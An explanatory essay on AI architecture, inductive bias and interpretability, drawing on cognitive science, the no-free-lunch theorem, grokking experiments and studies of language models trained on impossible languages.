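# Can designers deliberately shape an AI system's architecture when training makes it opaque?

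## What counts as an AI system's architecture

In machine learning, an architecture is the plan of a neural network, which specifies the number and width of its layers, the operations each layer performs and how the layers connect. Engineers write this plan in code, but training sets the values of the weights, the numbers (often billions) that determine how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. Most of what the finished system can do depends on these values, so some writers use "architecture" for the internal organisation that training produces, while others use it for the plan alone. Whether designers can deliberately shape an AI system's architecture depends a good deal on which meaning is intended.

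### The parts of a language model

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents it. The network keeps one such list for every position in the text and repeatedly adds to its numbers. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

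Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers add to each position's list of numbers. Attention heads carry information between positions. For each position, a head calculates how relevant the earlier positions are and adds a weighted mix of the information they hold. MLP layers work on one position at a time, multiplying its list by large tables of weights with a simple non-linear step in between. Each layer of a transformer has a set of attention heads and an MLP layer, and a model stacks many such layers. At the end, a final table of weights turns each list into a probability for every token that might come next.

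The smallest version of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each and a residual stream 768 numbers wide. Those figures and a few others like them make up nearly the whole architectural plan for a model with about 124 million weights.

Before training, the weights are random and the predictions are useless. Training needs a score to improve, and that score is the loss. For a language model, the loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of about 1.39 (using natural logarithms). Its perplexity, the same measure on another scale, is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. It works out, for each weight, how the loss would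 change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that helps:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss for that weight

In *Minimal Rationalism*, the philosopher Andy Clark describes a landscape with one horizontal direction for each of a network's weights and with height representing the network's error. The network is a point on this surface, and training moves it downhill. It reaches the bottom if the surface is a single basin, but if there are several valleys it can get stuck in a shallow one, because leaving would mean going uphill first.

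Developers repeat this kind of process in stages. Pretraining is the first and by far the largest, and usually consists of predicting text. Post-training then uses examples or rewards to shape how the model behaves, for instance so that it answers questions instead of continuing them. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers use it within post-training, and customers and researchers use it afterwards for their own purposes.

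### Three meanings of the word

The written architecture consists of the layers, connections, sizes and operations that engineers specify in code. The people who wrote it can see all of it.

The learned structure is the internal organisation that training leaves in the weights. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives an example from its work in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). When someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, an internal pattern that stands for Dallas activates another that stands for Texas, and Texas together with "capital" activates Austin. A small set of connected components that carries out an identifiable computation like this is called a circuit. No engineer wrote this circuit, and a model built with the same code but trained only on chess games would not have it.

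The weights at the start of a training stage fall between these two. Before pretraining they are random numbers, but engineers choose their range, which can matter. Clark discusses a tiny network that has to learn "exclusive or", the rule that an output is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The error surface for this problem has many dips. Training can get stuck in one if the initial weights are large, but it reaches a solution from small random weights. Before fine-tuning, the weights are those that pretraining produced. The structure learned in one stage is therefore part of the next stage's starting structure, which is the written architecture and weights that a learner has before that stage.

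Whether opaque training produces an AI system's architecture depends on what "architecture" means. Training produces the learned structure but not the written architecture. It also produces the starting weights when developers fine-tune an existing model, but not when they begin pretraining. Amodei makes a similar distinction. He says developers set the basic architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and the mechanisms by which the model works emerge from these.

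The border between architecture and what training produces is not perfectly sharp, because some training procedures add or delete connections. Engineers write the rule for these changes, but they do not pick which connections remain.

### Functional architecture

Cognitive scientists were debating what counts as a mind's architecture decades before transformers existed. In *Computation and cognition* (1980), Zenon Pylyshyn defined a mind's functional architecture as the fixed capacities that goals, beliefs and inferences cannot influence. He attributed everything else in behaviour to what the mind represents, meaning what it knows, wants or has concluded.

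Pylyshyn, in *What is Cognitive Science?*, illustrates this with an imaginary box that emits electrical pulses. A double pulse nearly always comes before a single one, except after one particular longer pattern, when the order is reversed. An observer could model this regularity accurately and still know almost nothing about how the box works. The box is transmitting English words in Morse code, and the regularity is the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box sends German words instead, the pattern disappears, even though the wiring is the same. The test is which regularities survive when the system is given different information but its physical structure stays the same. Stevan Harnad (2000), in *Re: Pylyshyn on Cognitive Architecture*, adds a human case. People who know that the moon is the same size on the horizon as overhead still see it as bigger on the horizon. Their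 knowledge cannot affect whatever produces the illusion, so the illusion belongs to the architecture.

Part of this applies easily to language models. A chatbot that answers in English until a user writes in French shows the same kind of regularity as the Morse example. The longest text the network can take in at once stays the same whatever the user writes, so that limit is part of the architecture. Functional architecture doesn't have to be inborn or written by anyone. Pylyshyn allows that people may acquire some of their cognitive capacity through practice or maturation, so a circuit formed in a network by training could qualify too.

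Pylyshyn's test is hard to apply to a neural network because it is unclear what counts as the network's beliefs. In most deployed models, the weights stay fixed during a conversation. If only the text of the conversation counts as belief, then every weight belongs to the architecture, including those that encode the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. But Pylyshyn wanted to keep facts like that out of the architecture. If the facts in the weights count as beliefs too, the test requires changing them without changing the machinery, and the standard transformer design has no separate place for facts.

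*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) argues against neural networks as models of the mind partly because their memory can't be expanded without changing their architecture. The paper describes an architecture as roughly the basic operations, resources and principles that a user's manual would cover. Adding memory to a conventional computer leaves these unchanged. In a network, the weights are the only memory, and adding units to make room for more changes how the parts connect, which changes the architecture. This is only partly true of transformers, because they also draw on the text in their prompt. A longer prompt gives the model more to work with without changing any weights, so within limits it provides something like the separate memory that Fodor and Pylyshyn found missing. It does not help with what a model acquires in training, because all of that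 goes into the weights.

### Three kinds of innateness

The second older distinction comes from developmental psychology, where researchers asked what it could mean for a child to be born with language, or with an understanding of objects or other minds. Elman, Bates, Johnson and colleagues (1996), in *Rethinking Innateness*, separated three ways in which biology might constrain what a child comes to know. It might fix representations, by specifying the fine connections between neurons; architecture, by specifying types of neuron, layers and links between regions; or timing, by setting the schedule on which parts of the brain develop. Elman (1999), in *Origins of language*, lists counterparts for each in brains and in artificial networks. The scheme extends fairly easily to language models.

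| What is innate | In a brain | In a small neural network | In a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representations | Synapses, specific microcircuits | Weights set before learning | Weights from an earlier training stage |
| Architecture | Neuron types, layers of cortex, links between regions | Activation function, number of layers, links between subnetworks | Number of layers and heads, width of the residual stream, a separate network for images |
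| Timing | Waves of synaptic growth and pruning | Data in increments, networks that grow | Order of the data, learning-rate schedule, sequence of stages |

*Rethinking Innateness* all but rules out innate representations for higher-level human knowledge such as grammar. One reason is that when researchers transplanted fetal cortex in animals from one area to another, or redirected visual signals to the auditory cortex, the tissue took on properties suited to its new input. Another is that the genome is too small to specify the brain's wiring. Elman cites an estimate that a cell-by-cell description of the adult human body would take about 5 × 10²⁸ bits, while the genome holds about 10⁹. Some philosophers dispute that this evidence settles the matter for minds.

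The kind of innateness that looks least plausible in children is routine in language models. The code that defines a transformer is short, as a genome is, but developers don't have to start from the code alone. They can copy every weight of a trained model into a new one, and they do something like this each time they fine-tune. Another difference, between these models and the small networks of the 1990s, matters more for design. Researchers built representations into those networks by setting the weights by hand, so they had some idea of what the weights would do. A developer who fine-tunes a pretrained model builds in an enormous amount of knowledge that nobody wrote or has fully listed.

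The book's other main distinction, between mechanism and content, applies better to AI systems. A specialised ability does not imply a specialised mechanism for learning it, and *Rethinking Innateness* suggests that general-purpose mechanisms probably produce most specialised abilities. In transformers, for example, the specification of an attention head includes nothing about capitals or grammar, yet circuits for both can form from attention heads.

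The threefold scheme does not clearly separate representations from architecture. Clark shows that an engineer can often get the same benefit in several ways. One network learned to calculate calendar dates only after its designer divided it into three subnetworks, one for each part of the problem, whereas a single undivided network failed on the same data. Another network failed to learn an artificial grammar until its designer fed it the training sentences in batches, each preparing it for the next. Gradually expanding the network's short-term memory had the same effect with unsorted sentences, because at first only short, simple structures fitted into that memory. Setting some of the weights by hand can also divide a network into modules. Classifying such cases under representations, architecture or timing shows where the engineer intervened, but little about what the network gained.

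Clark explains that a network has no firm division between its knowledge and the device that uses it, because the weights are both. *Rethinking Innateness* reserves "knowledge" for the detailed pattern of connections, so a layout of layers can favour a piece of knowledge without containing it. Clark doubts that we can rely much on this distinction. Dividing a network into three parts already builds in the information that the task has three parts, and this differs from setting weights by hand mainly in how general the information is. Clark's view seems to fit pretrained language models better. Their general ways of processing text and their particular facts about the world are stored in the same weights, so a developer who adjusts one may disturb the other.

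### The sceptical argument

With these distinctions, we can state a doubt about AI design fairly precisely. "Contents" here means whatever a system is supposed to acquire, whether facts, skills, languages or values.

1. The structure a learner starts with makes some contents easier to learn than others.
2. Training, and not the engineers, leaves much of the structure that matters.
3. Designers cannot read the structure that training leaves.
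4. Nobody can deliberately fit to a purpose a structure that they cannot read.

Therefore, designers cannot fit that structure to the contents they intend the system to acquire.

The four premises need different kinds of evidence, and the sections that follow test them in turn.

Premise 1 matters because a poor fit between structure and contents would do no harm if a network could learn anything equally easily. Clark points out that even a so-called blank network has a certain number of units in a certain arrangement and a rule for learning. In a related complaint, Marcus (2018) argued that the developers of AlphaGo and its successors, Google DeepMind's Go-playing programs, overstated their case when they described the training as starting from a blank slate. Some starting structure is always present, but that alone does not show how strongly it favours one outcome over another. Machine-learning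 researchers call this preference inductive bias.

Premise 2 is limited by the word "much", so the conclusion is too. Engineers can read the written architecture. If it largely determined what a network learns easily, the sceptic would be right only about a minor part of the system.

Sceptics have a fair reply to engineers who take offence at premise 3. According to *Why does gradient descent matter?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, experts know plenty about how an AI grows but very little about how the grown AI works inside. Amodei, who is far more hopeful about reading networks, gave a similar account in 2025. But he also reported that researchers had found more than 30 million features, patterns of activity that match recognisable concepts, in a single mid-sized commercial model, and he guessed that even a small model may contain a billion. Whether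 such partial knowledge counts as being able to read a network depends on what the designer needs to know, and "opaque" has more than one sense.

Premise 4 sounds like common sense, which may be why people rarely defend it. Amodei compares training to growing a plant. The gardener chooses the species and sets up a trellis, which determine roughly where the plant grows but not its exact shape. A sceptic could take this as an admission that designers lack precise control. One possible reply is that people adapted plants to their purposes long before anyone could read a genome, and that many of those purposes only require controlling roughly where the plant grows.

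## How starting structure makes some things easier to learn

Premise 1 of the sceptical argument is that starting structure makes some contents easier to learn than others. In a minimal sense, this is true of every learner, neural network or not. The size of the differences in practice is harder to settle, and researchers have revised their answers as datasets grew.

### Why every learner needs a bias

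A learner has to judge cases it has not seen, and its examples alone never settle them. Suppose objects have three yes-or-no properties, so there are eight possible kinds, and an unknown rule sorts them into two classes. There are 2⁸ = 256 such rules. After a learner has seen six kinds with their classes, four rules still fit everything it has seen. Two of them put the seventh kind in one class, and two put it in the other. A learner that only eliminated the rules its examples contradicted would have even odds on every new kind, however many it had seen.

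In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell used the word "bias" for any basis for choosing between generalisations other than their agreement with the examples. A preference for short rules is an inductive bias in this sense, and so is an assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together.

David Wolpert proved a general form of the point in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), and it became famous as the no-free-lunch theorem. For problems with two classes it runs as follows. Take any training set whose labels contain no mistakes, and treat every possible rule for sorting the inputs as equally likely. Score a learning algorithm by how often it misclassifies inputs outside the training set. Every algorithm then has the same average accuracy, 50%. In symbols, for any two algorithms A and B and any training set *d*,

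E(Φ | *d*, A) = E(Φ | *d*, B)

where Φ is the expected error outside the training set. An algorithm that beats guessing on some rules must do correspondingly worse than guessing on others. Even ordinary good practice gets no support from this average. In cross-validation, a researcher holds back part of the data, tests several algorithms on it and keeps the best. Keeping the worst would do equally well across all possible rules. *No Free Lunch Theorems*, a website about these results, traces the worry to David Hume, who argued that past regularities give us no reason to infer anything beyond what we have experienced.

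The no free lunch theorem gives equal weight to every possible rule. If all rules are equally likely, the training data carry no evidence about anything else, so nobody can learn from them. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) identifies this equal weighting as the weakness in a common argument that the theorem rules out general-purpose learners and that each subject needs its own. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, explain the problem in terms of compression. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs them. There are few short programs, so at most one string in 512 has a program even ten bits shorter than the string itself. Almost all possible datasets are therefore noise. Real data aren't like this, and Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of many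 real datasets to well below the size that random labels would need.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, accepts that the world is not uniform and says he never meant the theorem to suggest otherwise. But he points out that knowing this is not enough to choose an algorithm. An algorithm does well to the extent that it is aligned with the problems it will face, so a designer has to assume something about those problems.

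Goldblum and colleagues propose an assumption of this kind and give evidence for it. They argue that real problems tend to be simple and that neural networks tend to favour simple answers too. They arranged tables of airline delays and advertising clicks as if they were pictures, fed them to networks designed for photographs, and could still prove that the networks would generalise. Language models with random, untrained weights also favoured simple continuations of number sequences. So an inductive bias can be useful for a subject without being tailored to it. But this supports only a weak version of premise 1. A general preference for simplicity makes most real contents easier to learn than noise, but it may do little to make one realistic content easier to learn than another.

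### What a network can represent and what it learns readily

A network can represent a rule if some setting of its weights computes that rule. It learns the rule easily if training reaches such a setting with a reasonable number of examples. Image networks can have great difficulty learning a rule even when they can represent it.

A layer that turns one 32 by 32 grey image into another has 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for each pair of input and output, which makes 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights. A 3 by 3 convolution computes each output from the matching pixel and its eight neighbours, using the same nine weights across the whole image, so it has nine weights in total. These counts leave out any constants the layers may add.

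The fully connected layer can represent everything the convolution can. An engineer could turn it into the convolution by setting most of its weights to zero and repeating nine values across the rest. But in training, the fully connected layer has to learn to detect an edge separately at every position, while the convolution learns this once for all positions.

That advantage depends on how images are structured, and shuffling the pixels of every image in the same fixed order removes it. The shuffle loses no information, because anyone who knows the order can undo it. The fully connected layer faces the same problem as before with its inputs renumbered, and since its starting weights are random, no pixel had a special place to begin with. But the convolution now combines nine unrelated pixels at a time.

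Ivan (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, ran this test. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten categories, shuffling the pixels reduced a convolutional network's accuracy from 88.9% to 57.3%. A fully connected network scored 59.3% with or without shuffling. On handwritten digits, a much easier task, the convolutional network's accuracy fell only from 99.5% to 98.2%, so a badly fitting bias can do little harm when the task is easy. On the shuffled photographs, the convolutional network still scored far above the 10% expected from guessing. Its last layers were fully connected, which probably helped.

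Ivan's two networks differed in size, so part of the gap on normal photographs may come from capacity rather than bias. A tutorial by Yidi Qi in Howard, Qi and Silva (2026), *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, compares two networks of nearly equal size. Both sort elliptic curves, a kind of equation that number theorists study, into two types using a sequence of 1,229 numbers for each curve. A convolutional network with 39,714 weights classified 99.88% of new curves correctly, and a fully connected one with 39,922 weights classified 99.13% correctly, or about 4 mistakes versus 30 among 3,468 curves. Qi cautions that the task is too easy for the size of the gap to mean much, although its direction is as expected.

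### Hard constraints and soft preferences

A convolution is a hard constraint because training cannot make it connect distant pixels in one step. Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that designers should mostly use soft preferences, which leave every solution possible but favour some over others.

Wilson's running example is fitting a curve to points. A curve can be a sum of powers of *x*, each multiplied by a weight. An engineer who expects something close to a straight line could forbid every power above the first. Or the engineer could allow powers up to the fifteenth and make the higher ones increasingly expensive:

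total loss = misfit to the points + γ*w*₁² + γ²*w*₂² + γ³*w*₃² + …, with γ greater than 1

A penalty on a curve's higher powers favours a line when the points lie on a line. When the points bend, the higher powers improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. In Wilson's comparison, a fifteenth-power curve with this penalty did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised fifteenth-power curve, at every amount of data and on both simple and complicated targets. Wilson also reports work on networks with a soft preference for a symmetry, such as giving the same answer when a molecule is rotated. These networks often did as well as networks with the symmetry built in, and much better when the data followed the symmetry only roughly.

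Unlike a preference, a hard constraint can guarantee that a network has a certain property. For example, Qi's tutorial includes a network for graphs (points joined by arrows) whose design ensures that its answer doesn't depend on how the points are numbered. This holds exactly for every input, even before training. A network that had to learn this property from examples would learn it only approximately.

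Probability theory gives a way to measure how strong a preference is. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), a textbook, treats inductive biases in Bayesian terms, as assumptions about the right answer that are in place before any observation. In those terms each rule has a prior probability, and evidence multiplies the odds in its favour:

odds after the data = odds before × (probability of the data if the rule is true ÷ probability of the data if it is false)

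One bit of evidence doubles the odds. A rule with a prior of 2⁻¹⁰ (about one in a thousand) needs 10 bits to reach even odds, and one with a prior of 2⁻²⁰ (about one in a million) needs 20. If the rule predicts each example with certainty and its rivals give that example a probability of one half, each example provides one bit, so the less favoured rule needs ten more examples. If the rivals predict each example with probability 0.9, each provides only 0.15 bits, and the difference grows to about 66 examples. A rule with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, which makes a zero prior the Bayesian counterpart of a hard constraint.

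Gradient descent does not work through a table of priors, so for neural networks this is partly an analogy. But the same quantity appears in a theorem that Wilson and Goldblum and colleagues both apply to them. Suppose someone fixes a prior *P* over rules before seeing *n* training examples, and measures error on a scale from 0 to 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/*P*) + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*]

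for whichever rule training arrives at. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the second term is 0.070 for a rule with a prior of 2⁻¹⁰ and 0.092 for one with a prior of 2⁻²⁰. The less favoured rule needs about 1,700 examples to get the same guarantee. The price of a poor prior is a fixed number of bits, so it matters a great deal with a hundred examples and hardly at all with a hundred million.

### Small transformers and modular arithmetic

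Two studies from 2026 slightly changed a transformer's written architecture and measured what it then learned easily. Both used modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. With 113 numbers, 50 + 80 gives 17. Researchers like this task because small transformers usually "grok" it: they memorise the training examples quickly, do badly on new ones for a long time, and then fairly suddenly get the new ones right. Earlier researchers had also examined the insides of trained networks and worked out the general solution they reach. The network represents each number as an angle and adds the angles, which wrap around after a full turn.

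In *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) varied the position of layer normalisation in a one-layer transformer. Layer normalisation rescales a list of numbers to a standard average and spread, which changes how a network learns without changing its capacity. Of the arrangements they compared, the network generalised fastest with layer normalisation only before the MLP. Placing it before the whole attention step helped only slightly. When they applied it only to the inputs that decide where attention goes, the network did not generalise within 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

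Their explanation is that a network without normalisation can memorise by using the overall size of the MLP's inputs, and normalising those inputs prevents this. Normalising the inputs that control attention, however, makes attention concentrate too narrowly, when the network needs information from both of the numbers it is adding.

Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, went further by designing a constraint to fit the known solution. If the solution consists of angles, the lengths of the network's internal lists are unnecessary. Yildirim therefore rescaled the residual stream to length one at every step, which puts every list on the surface of a sphere, and also limited the size of the output scores. The transformer trained on 30% of all possible sums and was tested on the rest. As a control, Yildirim used a task called S5, in which the network is given two rearrangements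 of five objects and must identify the single rearrangement equivalent to doing one after the other. There are 120 possible rearrangements and, unlike in addition, the order matters.

| Task | Standard transformer: mean epochs to generalise | Spherical transformer: mean epochs to generalise |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, low learning rate | 54,160 | 2,480 |
| Modular addition, higher learning rate | 7,800 | 820 |
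| Modular multiplication (to 95% accuracy) | 28,220 | 2,200 |
| S5 | 39,900, in 8 of 10 runs | never, in 10 runs of 100,000 |

The constraint made generalisation on addition about 22 times faster at the low learning rate and 9.5 times faster at the higher one. Raising the learning rate also made the standard transformer generalise about seven times faster, with no change to the architecture. On S5, the spherical networks got every training example right but stayed close to chance on the rest.

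Yildirim also replaced learned attention with a plain average of the three input tokens. This suits addition, where order doesn't matter, and it removed the delay there too. On S5 the same change brought standard transformers to about 99% accuracy but did not speed them up.

The failure on S5 is the most informative result, because if the sphere simply made training more stable, it should have helped there too. Yildirim argues that the constraint has to match the form of the solution. Networks that solve S5 appear to sort rearrangements into separate families, which have no circular structure. The experiment doesn't fully establish this explanation, because Yildirim also tried fixing the size of the lists by putting them on a surface with flat faces and corners, and that failed on S5 too. The problem may therefore be any rigid limit on size, not roundness in particular. We also can't tell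 whether the spherical network couldn't represent a general solution to S5 or just didn't find one within 100,000 epochs at the learning rates Yildirim tried.

Under either explanation, changing a few lines of code made one thing much easier to learn and another apparently impossible to learn. This is a very clear example of premise 1, though in a single-layer network. Softening the constraint might avoid the damage. Yildirim discusses nGPT, a language transformer that also keeps its internal lists on a sphere but has adjustable scaling factors that can partly undo the restriction. Its developers reported that it trained 4 to 20 times faster than a standard transformer.

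### Data, scale and the bitter lesson

Many researchers doubt that starting structure matters much in large systems, and the field's history supports them. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that over 70 years of AI research, researchers have repeatedly built in what they know about a problem. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a more general method that makes better use of cheap computing overtakes them. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. Search and self-play succeeded in Go about twenty years later, and in speech recognition, statistical methods displaced hand-built knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton concludes that we should build in only methods that can discover structure, and leave out what we have discovered ourselves.

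Sutton chose these cases, and most concern detailed human expertise, which is much more specific than a rule about which pixels connect. He says that modern computer vision kept convolution and "certain kinds of invariances" and discarded the rest.

A year later, convolution also seemed unnecessary when there was enough training data. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut images into square patches and fed them to a nearly standard transformer as if they were words. This "vision transformer" started with no information about which patches were neighbours and had to learn all the spatial relations between them from data. After training on ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million labelled images, it was a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. With 14 million to 300 million images, it matched or beat them, and the team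 wrote that "large scale training trumps inductive bias." The largest version reached 88.55% on the ImageNet test, against 87.54% for a leading convolutional network trained on the same images, and took about a quarter of the computing to train.

Some of the vision transformers' advantage in 2020 probably came from newer designs and training methods, not from having less built-in structure. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) updated the design of a convolutional network and found that, with large-scale pretraining, it matched or outperformed similarly sized Swin transformers, a popular variant. *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith et al., 2023) trained convolutional networks on about four billion images and matched the published results of vision transformers trained with similar amounts of computing. The best of these networks reached 90.4% accuracy on ImageNet.

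So at scale, networks with convolution did about as well as networks without it. This supports the modest claim that enough data makes the difference disappear, rather than a strict reading of the bitter lesson, which predicts that convolution would hold networks back. A vision transformer needs a fixed amount of evidence to make up for not knowing about neighbouring pixels, and 300 million images easily provide it. It learns from data roughly what engineers built into convolutional networks by hand. Wilson reports that trained vision transformers can even respond more consistently than convolutional networks when an image shifts sideways, because small sampling errors spoil the built-in consistency of convolutions in practice.

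Training data can override an architecture's bias only for the kinds of input they cover. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reviews what happens with other inputs. Many networks use a step called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and such a network can only produce chains of straight segments. Rocha and colleagues trained small ones on the curve *y* = *x*². Going from 5 examples to 150 cut the error inside the training range by a factor of about eight, mainly because training put the corners between segments in better places. Outside that range, the network continues in a straight line while the curve keeps bending, and more examples from inside the range don't change this. The paper also cites an experiment with 20,910 models in which some architectures never generalised to new kinds of input, even with extensive data and training and enough capacity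 for the task.

### How far premise 1 holds for written architecture

A network's starting structure makes some things easier to learn than others. For the architecture that designers write, the size of this effect depends mostly on how much information the training data contain about the thing to be learned. If examples are plentiful and the architecture is flexible, different designs tend to reach similar results, though some need more training than others. The written architecture matters much more if examples are scarce, if the system has to handle cases unlike its training data, or if a hard constraint rules out the right answer.

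Large language models are mostly in the first situation during pretraining. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) argues that what large networks can represent matters less than their soft preferences among those possibilities. Experiments with unnatural languages have tested this claim. Post-training uses far fewer examples, so bias should matter more there, but by then most of the starting structure comes from the weights learned in pretraining.

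This result only partly supports the sceptic. Premise 1 is true, but where it holds because of architecture that engineers wrote, they can at least read the structure responsible. Reading it doesn't necessarily tell them what its effects will be. Singh and colleagues needed experiments to find out which position of a single normalisation step would help and which would stop generalisation. Developers who use automated architecture search leave this kind of trial and error to a program. Yildirim chose a constraint deliberately, and it worked, but only because other researchers had already found out exactly what a network that can add looks like inside. Developers lack such a precise description of most of what they want a language model to learn.

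## Can language models learn languages that no human could?

Convolutional networks suit images because engineers built an assumption about images into them. A transformer's code contains nothing about nouns, verbs or sentences, so human language is a harder test of whether a general-purpose architecture makes some things easier to learn than others. Linguists have described languages that no community speaks and that, according to one influential theory, no child could learn. If transformers learn these languages as easily as English, their architecture lacks a bias that is central to human learning according to this theory.

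### What makes a language impossible

English speakers can turn a statement into a question by moving the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, so "The dog will bark" becomes "Will the dog bark?" The verb that moves is the third word in that sentence, the sixth in "The dog in the corner will bark", and the eighth in "The dog that will chase the cat will bark", where an earlier "will" stays in place. A rule that moved the third word would work only for the first sentence. Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, explains that rules that depend on how phrases nest inside one another are everywhere in human languages. Linguists know of no language with a grammatical rule that can only be stated by counting words.

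Noam Chomsky argues that children are born with a "universal grammar" that excludes rules based on counting. In 2023, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in The New York Times that programs like ChatGPT have no such limits and learn humanly possible and impossible languages "with equal facility".

The evidence about people is thinner than this suggests. Raising a child on an impossible language would be deeply unethical, as Kallini and Potts (2025) note in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, so researchers have taught invented rules to adults instead. Chemla and Nefdt (2024), in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, describe a study in which neither Christopher, a man with an exceptional gift for languages, nor the comparison groups could learn rules that ignored sentence structure. In brain-imaging studies, activity in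 part of Broca's area, a region involved in grammar, rose when people applied structure-based rules and fell when they applied rules based on word position. But *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* points out that in one such study people learned an impossible version of Italian about as fast and as accurately as the real one. Hunter allows for this, since adults may solve such a task with other mental abilities. "Impossible" therefore means something like "outside what children acquire in the normal way", and *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) argues that linguists still have no solid theory of which languages those are.

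### Training models on altered English

Researchers make impossible languages by applying a rule to every sentence of a real one. They usually compare the result with a control that contains the same extra markers in a natural or harmless place.

| Alteration | Altered sentence | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Local shuffle: swap each pair of words | Cleans he very his bookshelf messy | He cleans his very messy bookshelf |
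| Partial reversal: reverse everything after a marker R | He cleans his R bookshelf messy very | He cleans his R very messy bookshelf |
| Counting: put the verb's singular marker S four words after it | He clean his very messy bookshelf S | He clean S his very messy bookshelf |

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, made twelve altered versions of English and three controls from a collection of about 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child might hear. They trained five small GPT-2 models from random weights on each version and measured perplexity on new sentences throughout training. The controls always had the lowest perplexity. Random shuffling gave the highest, followed by fixed shuffles, which scramble all sentences of the same length in the same way. Reversed sentences and displaced markers differed only slightly from the controls.

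Overall perplexity isn't very sensitive to whether a model has learned a counting rule, because the rule affects only one token per verb. If failing to predict the marker adds two bits to the model's total loss on a 20-token sentence, perplexity rises by only about 7%. Kallini and colleagues therefore also measured how well the models predicted the marker itself. Predictions were best when the marker came straight after the verb, worse when it came four tokens later, and worst when it came four words later. The models still learned all three rules to some extent.

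Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 has a bias towards information locality, meaning it learns more easily when words that help predict one another are close together, as they tend to be in real languages. Removing the component that encodes each token's position did not change the main findings, so the bias probably does not come from it.

The pattern did not hold consistently in other languages. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text in nine languages, from Danish to Hebrew, and on six altered versions of each. The real language had the lower average perplexity during training in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give (p = 0.892). Local shuffling made learning harder in eight of the nine languages, but full reversal and swapping the first and third words each did so in only two. The choice of language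 mattered more than the alterations. Russian and Italian, altered or not, were harder for GPT-2 than every altered version of the other seven.

This is good evidence against a general advantage for real languages, but weaker evidence that the versions are equally easy to learn. Counting which version did better ignores the size of the gap, and most of the paired learning curves nearly coincided. The reported computing time was about 81 hours, at about an hour per run, which is just enough for one run on each of the 81 datasets, so many of the small differences could be due to chance. Ziv and colleagues also tested their counting rule using only overall perplexity.

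In a small replication, *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (Wang and Ma, 2026) tested two altered forms of English. One reversed every sentence. The other put "NOT" at the start of sentences with an even number of words and at the end of sentences with an odd number. On 10,000 simple generated sentences, GPT-2 finished with a loss of 0.83 on English, 1.63 with the "NOT" rule and 1.81 on reversed English. On the child-sized collection of text that Kallini and colleagues used, the losses were 2.81, 2.73 and 3.54, in the same order. The differences were much smaller for an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one step at a time. But Wang and Ma ran each condition only once, which they say rules out statistical inference. Their large gap for reversed English also conflicts with both earlier studies, and a single run cannot show whether the cause is chance, the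 training set-up or something about reversal.

### Do the difficult languages show a language-like bias?

In a 2025 article, Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, who also co-authored the Kallini study, cited results like these as evidence that transformers have inductive biases that align with human language. By this they meant soft preferences, not hard constraints. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, reply that the only very hard languages in the Kallini study were random or extremely complicated, and that the models learned several others almost as easily as English. They think failure on scrambled text shows little, since any learner must do badly on something, but that success on impossible languages counts against the models as theories of human learning.

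Bowers and Mitchell are right about random shuffling. Ten different words can come in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, so choosing one at random adds up to log₂ 10! ≈ 21.8 bits of noise to a ten-word sentence. No learner can predict that noise, whatever its architecture. The other alterations are different, because they follow a fixed rule that can be undone. The loss on a whole sentence is

−log *p*(sentence) = sum of −log *p*(each word, given the words before it)

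and reversing every sentence leaves the probability of each one unchanged. A perfect predictor would have the same total loss on backwards English as on English, so any gap that remains must come from the learner or its training.

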